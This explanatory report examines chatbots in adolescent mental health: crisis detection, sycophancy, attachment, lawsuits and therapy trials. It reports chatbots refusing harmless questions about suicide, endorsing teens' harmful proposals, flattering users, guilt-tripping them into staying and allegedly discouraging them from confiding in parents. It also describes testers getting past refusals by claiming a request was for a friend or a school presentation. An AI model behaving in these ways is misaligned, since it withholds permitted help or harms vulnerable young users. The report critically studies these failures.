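A chatbot that misdiagnoses a child can still protect her if it detects that she is thinking of suicide and gets her to someone who can help. It can also identify depression correctly but miss the risk of suicide. According to SAMHSA, 10.3 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17, about 2.6 million people, had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, and 2.9 percent attempted it.

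Even the questionnaires that clinicians use are weak at identifying suicide risk. Viswanathan and colleagues found only one adequate study of a suicide-risk screen for adolescents, which reported a sensitivity of 87 to 91 percent and a specificity of 60 percent. About a fifth of the students in that study were at risk. Among 1,000 such students, a screen with 90 percent sensitivity would find 180 of the 200 at risk but would also flag 320 of the 800 who were not. False alarms are more tolerable for suicide risk than for a diagnosis, since the next step can be as simple as a conversation with an adult. Two trials with 2,675 high school students also found no harm from asking about suicide. A chatbot should therefore lean toward asking.

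A chatbot's reply can still fail in several ways. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, a text-message service for people in crisis, is the fullest account. They reviewed tests of general-purpose and companion chatbots, a subject that teenagers' deaths had made urgent. Chatbots have become much better at responding to a teenager who says outright that she wants to die, and most now offer crisis resources. They do worse when the signs are indirect or spread over many messages, which is how adolescents often talk about suicide. Some also refuse to answer harmless questions, such as what suicide is.

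In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, from August 2025, researchers posed as troubled teenagers to ten chatbots, eight in the role of a therapist and two companions. All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a depressed girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", three missed the veiled meaning and supported her. Across six harmful proposals, including hers, the therapist chatbots endorsed 25 percent on average and the companions 58 percent. The figure for companions is very rough because only two were tested, but Zuromski and colleagues also found that companions generally did worse than general-purpose chatbots in adolescent crises.

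Users who persist can get past a chatbot's safeguards. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers used the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44 percent of the time. When it refused, the researchers often got an answer by claiming the question was for a friend or a school presentation, excuses that a real 13-year-old could easily think of.

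Tests from autumn 2026 show that newer products still have problems. DistressBench, a study by the AI company Scale AI, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that the chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer the user to help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reported that in 35 percent of test conversations the model recognized the distress but did not refer the user to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The headline wrongly presents this as a percentage of chatbots. The failure was most common in conversations with several exchanges, where the models offered sympathy instead of a referral.

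Safety results can look contradictory partly because most studies use a single message written by a researcher. The latest models all score nearly perfectly on some existing tests, as Zuromski and colleagues point out, but a model can pass a single-message test and still fail in the tenth exchange of a real conversation. A referral doesn't guarantee help either. In one study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none reported calling the crisis line that the chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

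OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published in October, reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, no alert arrived. This matters because a parent who expects a warning may take silence to mean that the child is safe.

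The evidence therefore supports parents' caution more on danger than on diagnosis. Recent models sometimes matched clinicians in the tests of diagnosis, but chatbots repeatedly made mistakes in the crisis tests that a competent clinician should avoid. The comparison is slightly unfair, since few researchers have put clinicians through the same simulated chats, and clinicians are usually unavailable late at night.

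Evidence from real young users is scarce. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 percent said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0 percent said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. These rates are alarming, but they rely on the adolescents' recollections, and some may have counted a clumsy reply or a scene in a roleplay. Researchers would need to read the conversations to find out, and Zuromski and colleagues found no study of real chats between young people and chatbots.

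## Empathy, flattery and attachment

Parents in the Harvard survey also cared about what Powell calls the "level of empathy expressed by the chatbot". Many probably had more than expression in mind. Empathy can mean recognizing what someone feels, expressing concern about it, or actually caring what happens to that person. A good therapist does all three at once, so parents have seldom had a reason to separate them.

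### What a text can show

A written reply shows expressed concern directly. "That sounds really painful" is a concerned thing to write, whoever or whatever produced it.

Recognition is harder to judge, but the child can check it. If a boy writes that he doesn't mind that his friends had a party without him, and the chatbot replies that he may be hurt, he can confirm or correct this. A reply that names the wrong feeling, or is vague enough to suit anyone, shows poor recognition even if it sounds warm.

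Text alone doesn't show whether its writer cares. Language models learn from the writing of people who did care, so they can produce caring sentences even if they don't care themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever care. With people, we judge caring largely by what they do, such as a counselor phoning a girl the day after she misses her appointment.

A parent who asks for empathy could mean any of these. Most parents probably want at least the practical side of caring, someone who still worries about the child after the session and will act on it. A clinic could provide some of that by having a nurse follow up on a chatbot's conversations, but a teenager using ChatGPT alone has nobody to do this.

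### How people rate AI and human replies

The best known comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues. They had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that physicians had already answered on a public Reddit forum. Health professionals then rated both sets of replies without knowing which were ChatGPT's. The raters judged 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'.

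That gap is very large, but the comparison favored ChatGPT. The physicians were volunteers whose answers averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211, which left far more room for sympathy. The raters also weren't the people who had asked for help.

Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) used a comparison more favorable to humans in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In four experiments, 556 participants read accounts of good and bad personal experiences and compared AI and human replies. In one experiment, the human replies came from trained crisis responders. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments, even when the researchers disclosed which replies came from AI.

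Other experiments found that the AI label does matter. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. These participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than those who believed that AI had written theirs. Participants who suspected that a person had used AI to help write the reply also gave lower ratings.

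These results are compatible. Rubin and colleagues varied only the label, so they measured its effect alone. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts under their true labels, and the AI's better wording apparently outweighed any negative effect of the label. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found both effects in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions, but people felt less heard once they believed a reply came from AI.

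In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings most for replies that stressed shared emotion and care. This suggests that people will believe software understands them but doubt that it cares, which seems about right.

The raters in these comparisons were adults, and although some were no doubt parents, they weren't judging replies to their own children. The closest evidence on families comes from Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), *"I am here for you"*, which compared two styles of chatbot rather than AI with people. They showed two conversations about an everyday social problem to 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. In one, the chatbot wrote like a friend, with warm first-person promises of support, while in the other it stated plainly that it wasn't human and kept to information.

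The children more often preferred the friendly style, and parents were more likely than their children to prefer the plain one. Children rated the friendly chatbot as more trustworthy and emotionally closer, but no more helpful. Those who preferred it had more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends, than the other children. The children only read conversations with the chatbots, so the experiment measured first impressions. Still, it suggests that expressed empathy appeals most to children with these difficulties, whose parents have the most reason to worry about it.

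### When a supportive reply is bad help

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers train models to produce more of the replies that people rate highly, which teaches the models some flattery along with helpfulness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

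An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, produced an extreme case of flattery in April 2025. The updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the newsletter theinnovationattorney. OpenAI traced the fault to a training reward based on users' approval, which had weakened its main controls, and withdrew the update after four days. Newer models are probably less blatant, but training a model on users' approval still pushes it toward agreement.

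A 14-year-old who has eaten lunch alone all week might tell a chatbot that nobody likes her and ask it to confirm this. The most sycophantic reply would agree that her classmates have clearly rejected her and add that she deserves better. She may feel understood for the first time that day. But the chatbot would have confirmed her conclusion based only on her account of one bad week, and given her a reason to avoid the lunchroom on Monday.

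Reassurance can be a kind of flattery too, since it gives her something pleasant to hear instead of something accurate. The chatbot might reply that it's sure plenty of people like her, but it can't know that either, and she may conclude that it wasn't listening. If the reply does comfort her, the comfort may last an hour before she asks again.

A therapist would probably start by acknowledging that the week sounds lonely, without agreeing with her conclusion. They would then ask what happened on Monday, whether anyone behaved differently from the rest, and whether somebody has been spreading rumors. The answers matter because she may be partly right. If classmates are bullying her, she needs an adult to step in, but if one friend was ill and another had band practice, she needs a different explanation of the week. The therapist would also ask how long she has felt this way and whether she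 has thought about hurting herself. The two might end by agreeing on something small to try, such as texting one friend, and the therapist would ask about it next time.

This conversation is slower and less pleasant than one where the chatbot just agrees with her, and she might well rate it lower that evening. A current chatbot can ask all of these questions, and a good one often will. But she can also tell it to stop asking and just agree, and a therapist is less likely to do that.

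Experiments with adults support this worry. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

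### What the 92 percent figure can tell parents

This makes one of RAND's findings about young people hard to interpret. Of the roughly 190 people in the sample who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 92 percent called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The simple margin of error is roughly 4 points, so there's little doubt that most users were satisfied. But RAND's researchers caution that the figure may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users rather than the quality of the guidance.

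They are right to be careful. A high rating does little to distinguish good advice from flattery, since both would earn one. The figure also combines "somewhat" and "very" helpful, and a teenager who gives either answer may mean only that typing out the problem calmed her down.

However, the figure isn't evidence that the advice was bad. Many of the questions were probably simple, such as how to calm down before an exam, and a chatbot's standard suggestions for these are sound. Helping someone calm down also has some value. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School lists AI's patience, constant availability and niceness among its advantages, especially where clinicians are scarce. Researchers could learn more by having clinicians rate the replies, or by asking the same young people a month later whether the problem had improved.

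### Attachment and loneliness

Attachment here means a user comes to rely on a chatbot for closeness and misses it when it's gone. Companion chatbots are designed to encourage this. The character is always available, recalls earlier conversations, never seems bored, and makes no difficult demands. A shy 13-year-old can practice talking about himself without risking ridicule, but he can also get used to a companion that never disagrees and find his classmates difficult by comparison.

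Some products also make it harder to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps. The apps responded to more than a third of these farewells with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. Experiments with adults showed that these tactics kept people chatting after they had said goodbye.

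The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In an earlier set of studies, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with a companion chatbot relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching online videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use, but a week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends.

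*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat, so the finding about heavy use is only a correlation.

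Surveys of children have the same limitation. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, and that how they use them is tied to their mental health. According to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17* (2026), a study of students linked some uses with mental health concerns but did not establish cause.

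Lonely children may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make children lonelier by displacing friends, or something else, such as a move to a new school, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. The first explanation is very likely at least partly right, since children say they turn to chatbots when they are lonely. The second could also be true, and the two effects could reinforce each other. A convincing test would randomly give some teenagers access to a companion chatbot and follow their friendships for months, but few ethics boards would allow this without strong safeguards.

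### Lawsuits over the deaths of minors

Parents have taken the most serious allegations about attachment and flattery to court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the company's companion chatbot. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among her claims.

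Character.AI replied that the Constitution protects its chatbot's output as speech, and that product liability law doesn't cover services or intangible ideas. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces this defense. In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

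The first such case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who was 16. His parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argued that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The day they sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its answer to the suit that November, the company denied causing his death and said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

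In February 2026 the San Francisco court began to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. Only two of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion are about minors, Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

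A newer case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the family's account is right, the danger came from a general-purpose chatbot discussing ideas, without romance or an invented character, and a parent glancing at the screen might have mistaken it for schoolwork.

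The coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families' claims remain unproven. Their lawyers told the judge in July to expect at least 50 cases, and Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

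These cases are weak evidence of how often chatbots harm children. A complaint gives one side's account, suicide usually has several causes, and with so many teenagers using ChatGPT, some would have died by suicide whatever it wrote. The conversations could be much better evidence of how a chatbot fails, because they show what it wrote to a real child over weeks.

### The eight states' suits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and large passages are identical, so the number of suits adds little to the evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, including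 in statements to parents.

The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency. Arizona adds that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends, according to *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026). In a wider investigation, New York's attorney general demanded records about sycophancy in June on behalf of 42 states, as eWeek reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

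The eight states want financial penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It also said that no system can be perfect and called for industry-wide rules. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that the company will argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app.

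The second argument may matter less here than in the families' cases. The states are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so they could win by proving that OpenAI misled parents about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular child's death.

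## Whether chatbot therapy works, and on whom it has been tested

The lawsuits are about harm, but parents considering AI-led therapy also need to know whether it helps, because a harmless chatbot could still leave a depressed child no better.

### What a trial has to show

Without a comparison group, even a very large study can't show whether chatbot therapy works. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Vertsberger and colleagues of 10,387 American teenagers who used a well-being chatbot. Their average score on a standard well-being questionnaire rose from 39 to 54 out of 100. But teenagers probably start using such a chatbot when they feel low, and many would have felt better some weeks later anyway. Those who didn't improve may also have stopped answering the questionnaire.

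Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by randomly assigning people to the chatbot or a comparison group. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Everyone fills in the same symptom questionnaire before and after treatment, and ideally again months later, since depression often returns.

Suppose two groups of depressed teenagers start with an average score of 16 on a 27-point symptom scale. The chatbot group's average falls to 8 and the comparison group's falls to 12. The chatbot's effect is the 4-point difference between them. A headline reporting that chatbot users' symptoms fell by half would be true, but half of that fall would have happened without the chatbot.

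To combine trials that used different questionnaires, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. With a standard deviation of 6, the effect here would be 0.67. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the effect is 0.5, a random member of the chatbot group will do better than a random member of the comparison group about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

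The result also depends on what the comparison group does. Many trials use a waiting list, whose members get the chatbot only after the trial. They know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help because treatment is coming. The chatbot group gets attention and daily reminders and expects to improve, which could improve its scores even if the therapy did nothing. A chatbot that beats a waiting list is probably better than waiting, but it may be no better than a diary app or a friendly weekly phone call. The comparison is still useful to a family whose only alternative is to wait.

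Showing that a chatbot works as well as a therapist is much stronger evidence than showing that it beats a waiting list, but it takes a much larger trial. A trial with about 44 people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations over a waiting list. To have the same chance of showing that a chatbot is at most 0.2 standard deviations worse than a therapist, a trial would need about 390 people in each group, even if the two were equally effective. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" between a chatbot and a therapist hasn't shown that they are equally good.

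### The Therabot trial

Dartmouth's trial of Therabot is the best-known test of a generative therapy chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson's lab began building the system in 2019. Jacobson told FDA advisers that the team first trained models on peer-support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective. The team then had experts write training dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Building and evaluating Therabot took more than 100,000 human hours, according to Stanford's announcement of a talk by Jacobson, *Generative AI for Psychotherapy* (2026).

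Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that the trial used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

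Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression. Anxiety fell by 31 percent in the anxiety group, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent among those at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages describe change within the Therabot group, so they overstate Therabot's own effect if people on the waiting list also improved. But Therabot users improved significantly more than those on the waiting list in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks.

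People who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment. Users rated the app 4.9 out of 7 for similarity to a real therapist.

Staff read every message in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Thirteen is a small number for roughly 26,000 user messages, but it is about one for every eight people in the Therabot group. At that rate, a product with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections. Because staff intervened, the trial tested Therabot with human supervision, and the benefits and safety record might both be worse without it. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the trial's first author,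 said when the results came out that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the trial the top evidence rating, "excellent". That is fair for a randomized design, but a waiting list is still a weak comparison, and the rating doesn't show that the result applies to children.

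The trial included no children, but parents of a 16-year-old can still take some encouragement from it. A 16-year-old can type out a worry and examine it much as a young adult can, so some of the benefit would probably carry over if clinicians monitored the conversations as closely. Parents of a seven-year-old can infer almost nothing from the trial, because many children that age would struggle to type a useful answer, let alone question their own thoughts in writing.

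Several more trials of Therabot in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start in July 2026, according to a Dartmouth announcement. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the technology into use. That gives them a financial interest in the results, so trials by independent researchers would be especially valuable. In August, the local newspaper Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in approved studies and that Heinz couldn't say whether or when it would reach the market.

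### Trials with children and teenagers

Most trials with young people tested older chatbots that follow fixed rules or choose from prepared replies. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* (Feng, Hang and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 randomized trials with an average participant age between 12 and 25 and about 1,900 participants in total. At most four of these trials tested a generative chatbot. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 trials, mainly of people aged 15 to 39, and only three used generative methods. A third review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, covers only chatbots that deliver CBT.

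In the table, positive numbers favor the chatbot, and the 95 percent range is in brackets.

| Review | Effect on depression | Trials | Effect on anxiety | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, Hang and colleagues | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.82) | 10 | 0.42 (−0.04 to 0.87) | 10 |
| Feng, Tian and colleagues | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 17 | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) | 18 |
| *AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 10 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 8 |

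The reviews agree fairly well that the effect on depression is small to medium, though they aren't independent because they include some of the same trials. Feng, Hang and colleagues give 0.61 as their main figure, after dropping one outlying trial.

The evidence on anxiety is much weaker. When Feng, Hang and colleagues dropped an outlier and adjusted for trials that had probably gone unpublished, the estimated effect fell from 0.42 to 0.06. They suggest the effect may be small because chatbots seldom include exposure, in which a person gradually faces what they fear. This seems plausible, because a child who is afraid of dogs eventually has to spend time near one, and a scripted conversation can do little to bring that about.

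The benefit also depends on how ill the participants are. In the trials that Feng, Hang and colleagues combined, the effect on depression was 0.74 among young people who had symptoms but no diagnosis, and close to zero among those recruited without regard to symptoms. Parents seeking treatment rather than advice would most like to know about diagnosed patients, but only one trial on depression involved them, and its range, from −0.11 to 1.94, is too wide to be informative.

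There is also little research in clinics. Hawke, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, found ten studies of people aged about 11 to 24. Three were randomized trials, which covered only two chatbots. Some studies left out the most severely ill people. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues, for instance, tested a chatbot on 13 people aged 16 to 24 and excluded anyone with severe depression or frequent suicidal thoughts.

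Many participants also dropped out. In 17 of the 31 trials that Feng, Tian and colleagues reviewed, the chatbot group lost more than 20 percent of its members. If the chatbot wasn't helping those who quit, results from the rest would look too good. The most common complaint was repetitive and rigid conversation. Generative chatbots might hold people's interest better, and they had the largest effect on overall distress in that review. But their effect on depression, estimated from three trials, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

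Improvements may not last either. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. Feng, Hang and colleagues couldn't estimate longer-term effects because too few trials had measured them.

Most generative chatbots for teenagers are at an earlier stage of testing. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built on GPT-4o that encourages depressed young people to take up rewarding activities again. The researchers tested it on artificial users and had clinical experts evaluate it. This is a sensible safety step before a trial, but it can't show whether the chatbot relieves depression. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with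 digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a randomized trial with adolescents who overuse games or social media.

No generative therapy chatbot appears to have a completed trial in young children. Yang, Jin and colleagues searched for studies of any health chatbot for people under 19 and found nine, six of them without a comparison group. The only one designed for ages 4 to 12 prepared 80 children for a medical procedure. Children who used it were less anxious just beforehand, but this is little evidence about whether a chatbot can treat an anxiety disorder. *A Robot-Delivered Training Program to Improve Children's Mental Health and Resilience* (Zijp, Aardoom and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest mental health study in primary schools. It was a pilot, also without a comparison group, of a robot that taught Dutch pupils social skills and ways to handle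 unhelpful feelings.

A purpose-built scripted chatbot is reasonable to try for a 16-year-old with mild low mood, and her parents could expect a modest improvement over a few weeks. The trials don't support relying on one for severe depression. Parents of a seven-year-old would have to guess whether one would help.

### Chatbots alongside a therapist

Some researchers add a chatbot to human-led treatment. The example most relevant to young children is Pat, a generative assistant for parents. In *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues studied 88 caregivers in Argentina and Paraguay who were worried about a child's disruptive behavior. The children were 3 to 14 years old, with an average age of eight.

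Therapists taught the caregivers in groups, by video, how to praise good behavior, give clear instructions and use consequences. Between sessions, Pat took them through lessons and role-plays and answered questions as problems came up. A father whose son refused to turn off a game, for example, could ask Pat for advice during the argument. The therapists reviewed how each caregiver used Pat, gave feedback and assigned the next lessons.

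The caregivers liked Pat. Those measured at week eight had exchanged an average of 726 messages with it, and their attitude to the treatment averaged 4.5 out of 5. However, the study had no comparison group, and the analysis covered the caregivers' use and opinions, not whether the children behaved better. Recommendation scores held steady, but only 29 of the 88 caregivers gave more than one, so the scores don't show that the same people stayed satisfied. Most of the caregivers had university degrees. Two of the researchers are affiliated with ParenteAI, the company behind Pat. In an earlier study, Rivera-Cepeda and colleagues found fewer behavioral and emotional problems among children whose parents had four therapist sessions plus Pat, but they didn't assign families at random.

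This is still the most useful evidence for parents of a seven-year-old, because the adults do the typing and a therapist runs the program. Good evidence supports parent training without a chatbot, so joining such a program is a sensible choice for parents of a disruptive child. It is still unknown how much Pat adds. The results do not suggest that a seven-year-old should talk to a chatbot alone.

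One pilot tested a chatbot with students, whose situation is closer to a 16-year-old's. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, students who had a CBT chatbot as well as group counseling showed greater reductions in anxiety, but the pilot was too small to show that the chatbot was the cause. Heinz imagines a similar role for Therabot, guiding patients through exposure exercises set by their therapist. This could address the weak results on anxiety, since the therapist would choose the exercises and the chatbot would be available when the patient did them.

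Human contact may also reduce dropout. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA's advisers that people engage more with a trial when it includes some human contact.

### Whether AI does as well as professionals

In the Harvard survey, the more comfortable parents tended to expect AI to perform about as well as human professionals or better. Jacobson has similarly described Therabot's results as comparable to the best outpatient cognitive therapy. Therabot's users also reported a bond of trust and collaboration similar to the one patients report with human therapists.

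These comparisons are indirect, because Jacobson set the results beside those of other studies, whose patients may have been sicker or less willing to try new treatments. Volunteers who answer an online advertisement for an app probably like apps more than the average patient does. The participants' trust in the chatbot is encouraging, because trust usually goes with better results in ordinary therapy, but people can also trust a chatbot that flatters them. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

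Results from trials with stronger comparison groups conflict. Feng, Tian and colleagues found no significant advantage for chatbots over active comparisons, such as usual treatment, while Feng, Hang and colleagues found an effect of 0.62 on depression in five trials of this kind. The difference may arise because "active" comparisons range from ordinary care to an alternative exercise. Neither result shows that a chatbot works as well as a good therapist.

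*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that psychologists scored a chatbot's sessions on the scale they use for human therapists. The chatbot showed a great deal of empathy but didn't consistently adapt CBT techniques to the individual user. That weakness would matter more with children, because the same technique needs different words and examples for a 7-year-old than for a 16-year-old.

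Many families already have a general-purpose chatbot, so it is also useful to compare therapy chatbots with one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 60 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate advantage of the therapy chatbot over ChatGPT.

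Parents who are comfortable with these chatbots may turn out to be right. Most of these trials used programs much weaker than the chatbots families have now, and a current model could plausibly deliver CBT better than the original Therabot. But a chatbot that is better at conversation might not improve users' health. In November 2026, Shroff reported that a chatbot had not helped with anxiety or depression around the time of childbirth (*AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*).

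How chatbots compare with therapists is almost entirely untested in children. A fair trial for seven-year-olds would have to compare the chatbot with everything a child therapist does, including watching the child play, coaching the parents and talking to the school. The comparison is simpler for 16-year-olds because more of their therapy is conversation, which is where a generative chatbot has the best chance of matching a professional.

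## A professional's recommendation: clinicians, regulators and state law

Few parents will read the trials, so it makes sense that so many in the Harvard survey wanted a medical professional's recommendation. But pediatricians have very little evidence on which to base a recommendation for a generative therapy chatbot. When they suggest ibuprofen for a fever, they rely on trials in children, a label that a regulator has checked, and decades of experience with the drug.

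### Recommending, prescribing and supervising

A doctor who recommends a chatbot gives advice that the parents can take or leave, and may never hear what happened. A doctor who prescribes one decides that a particular patient should have it as treatment, and normally takes on some duty to check whether it is working. A clinician who supervises its use follows the conversations, or at least a summary of them, and can step in.

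A doctor can recommend, prescribe or monitor a chatbot without doing the other two. Most doctors who prescribe a pill don't watch the patient take it, and a company can hire clinicians to monitor a chatbot that nobody prescribed. Even if nobody is monitoring a chatbot, parents who hear that their pediatrician suggested it might reasonably assume that somebody is.

Before recommending a chatbot for a depressed 14-year-old, a careful pediatrician would want to see a trial in patients of similar age and severity of illness. She would also want to know whether the company has changed the program since the trial, what the program does if the child mentions suicide, and who is responsible if it fails. She would still have to examine the child herself, because a chatbot alone can't be trusted with the diagnosis.

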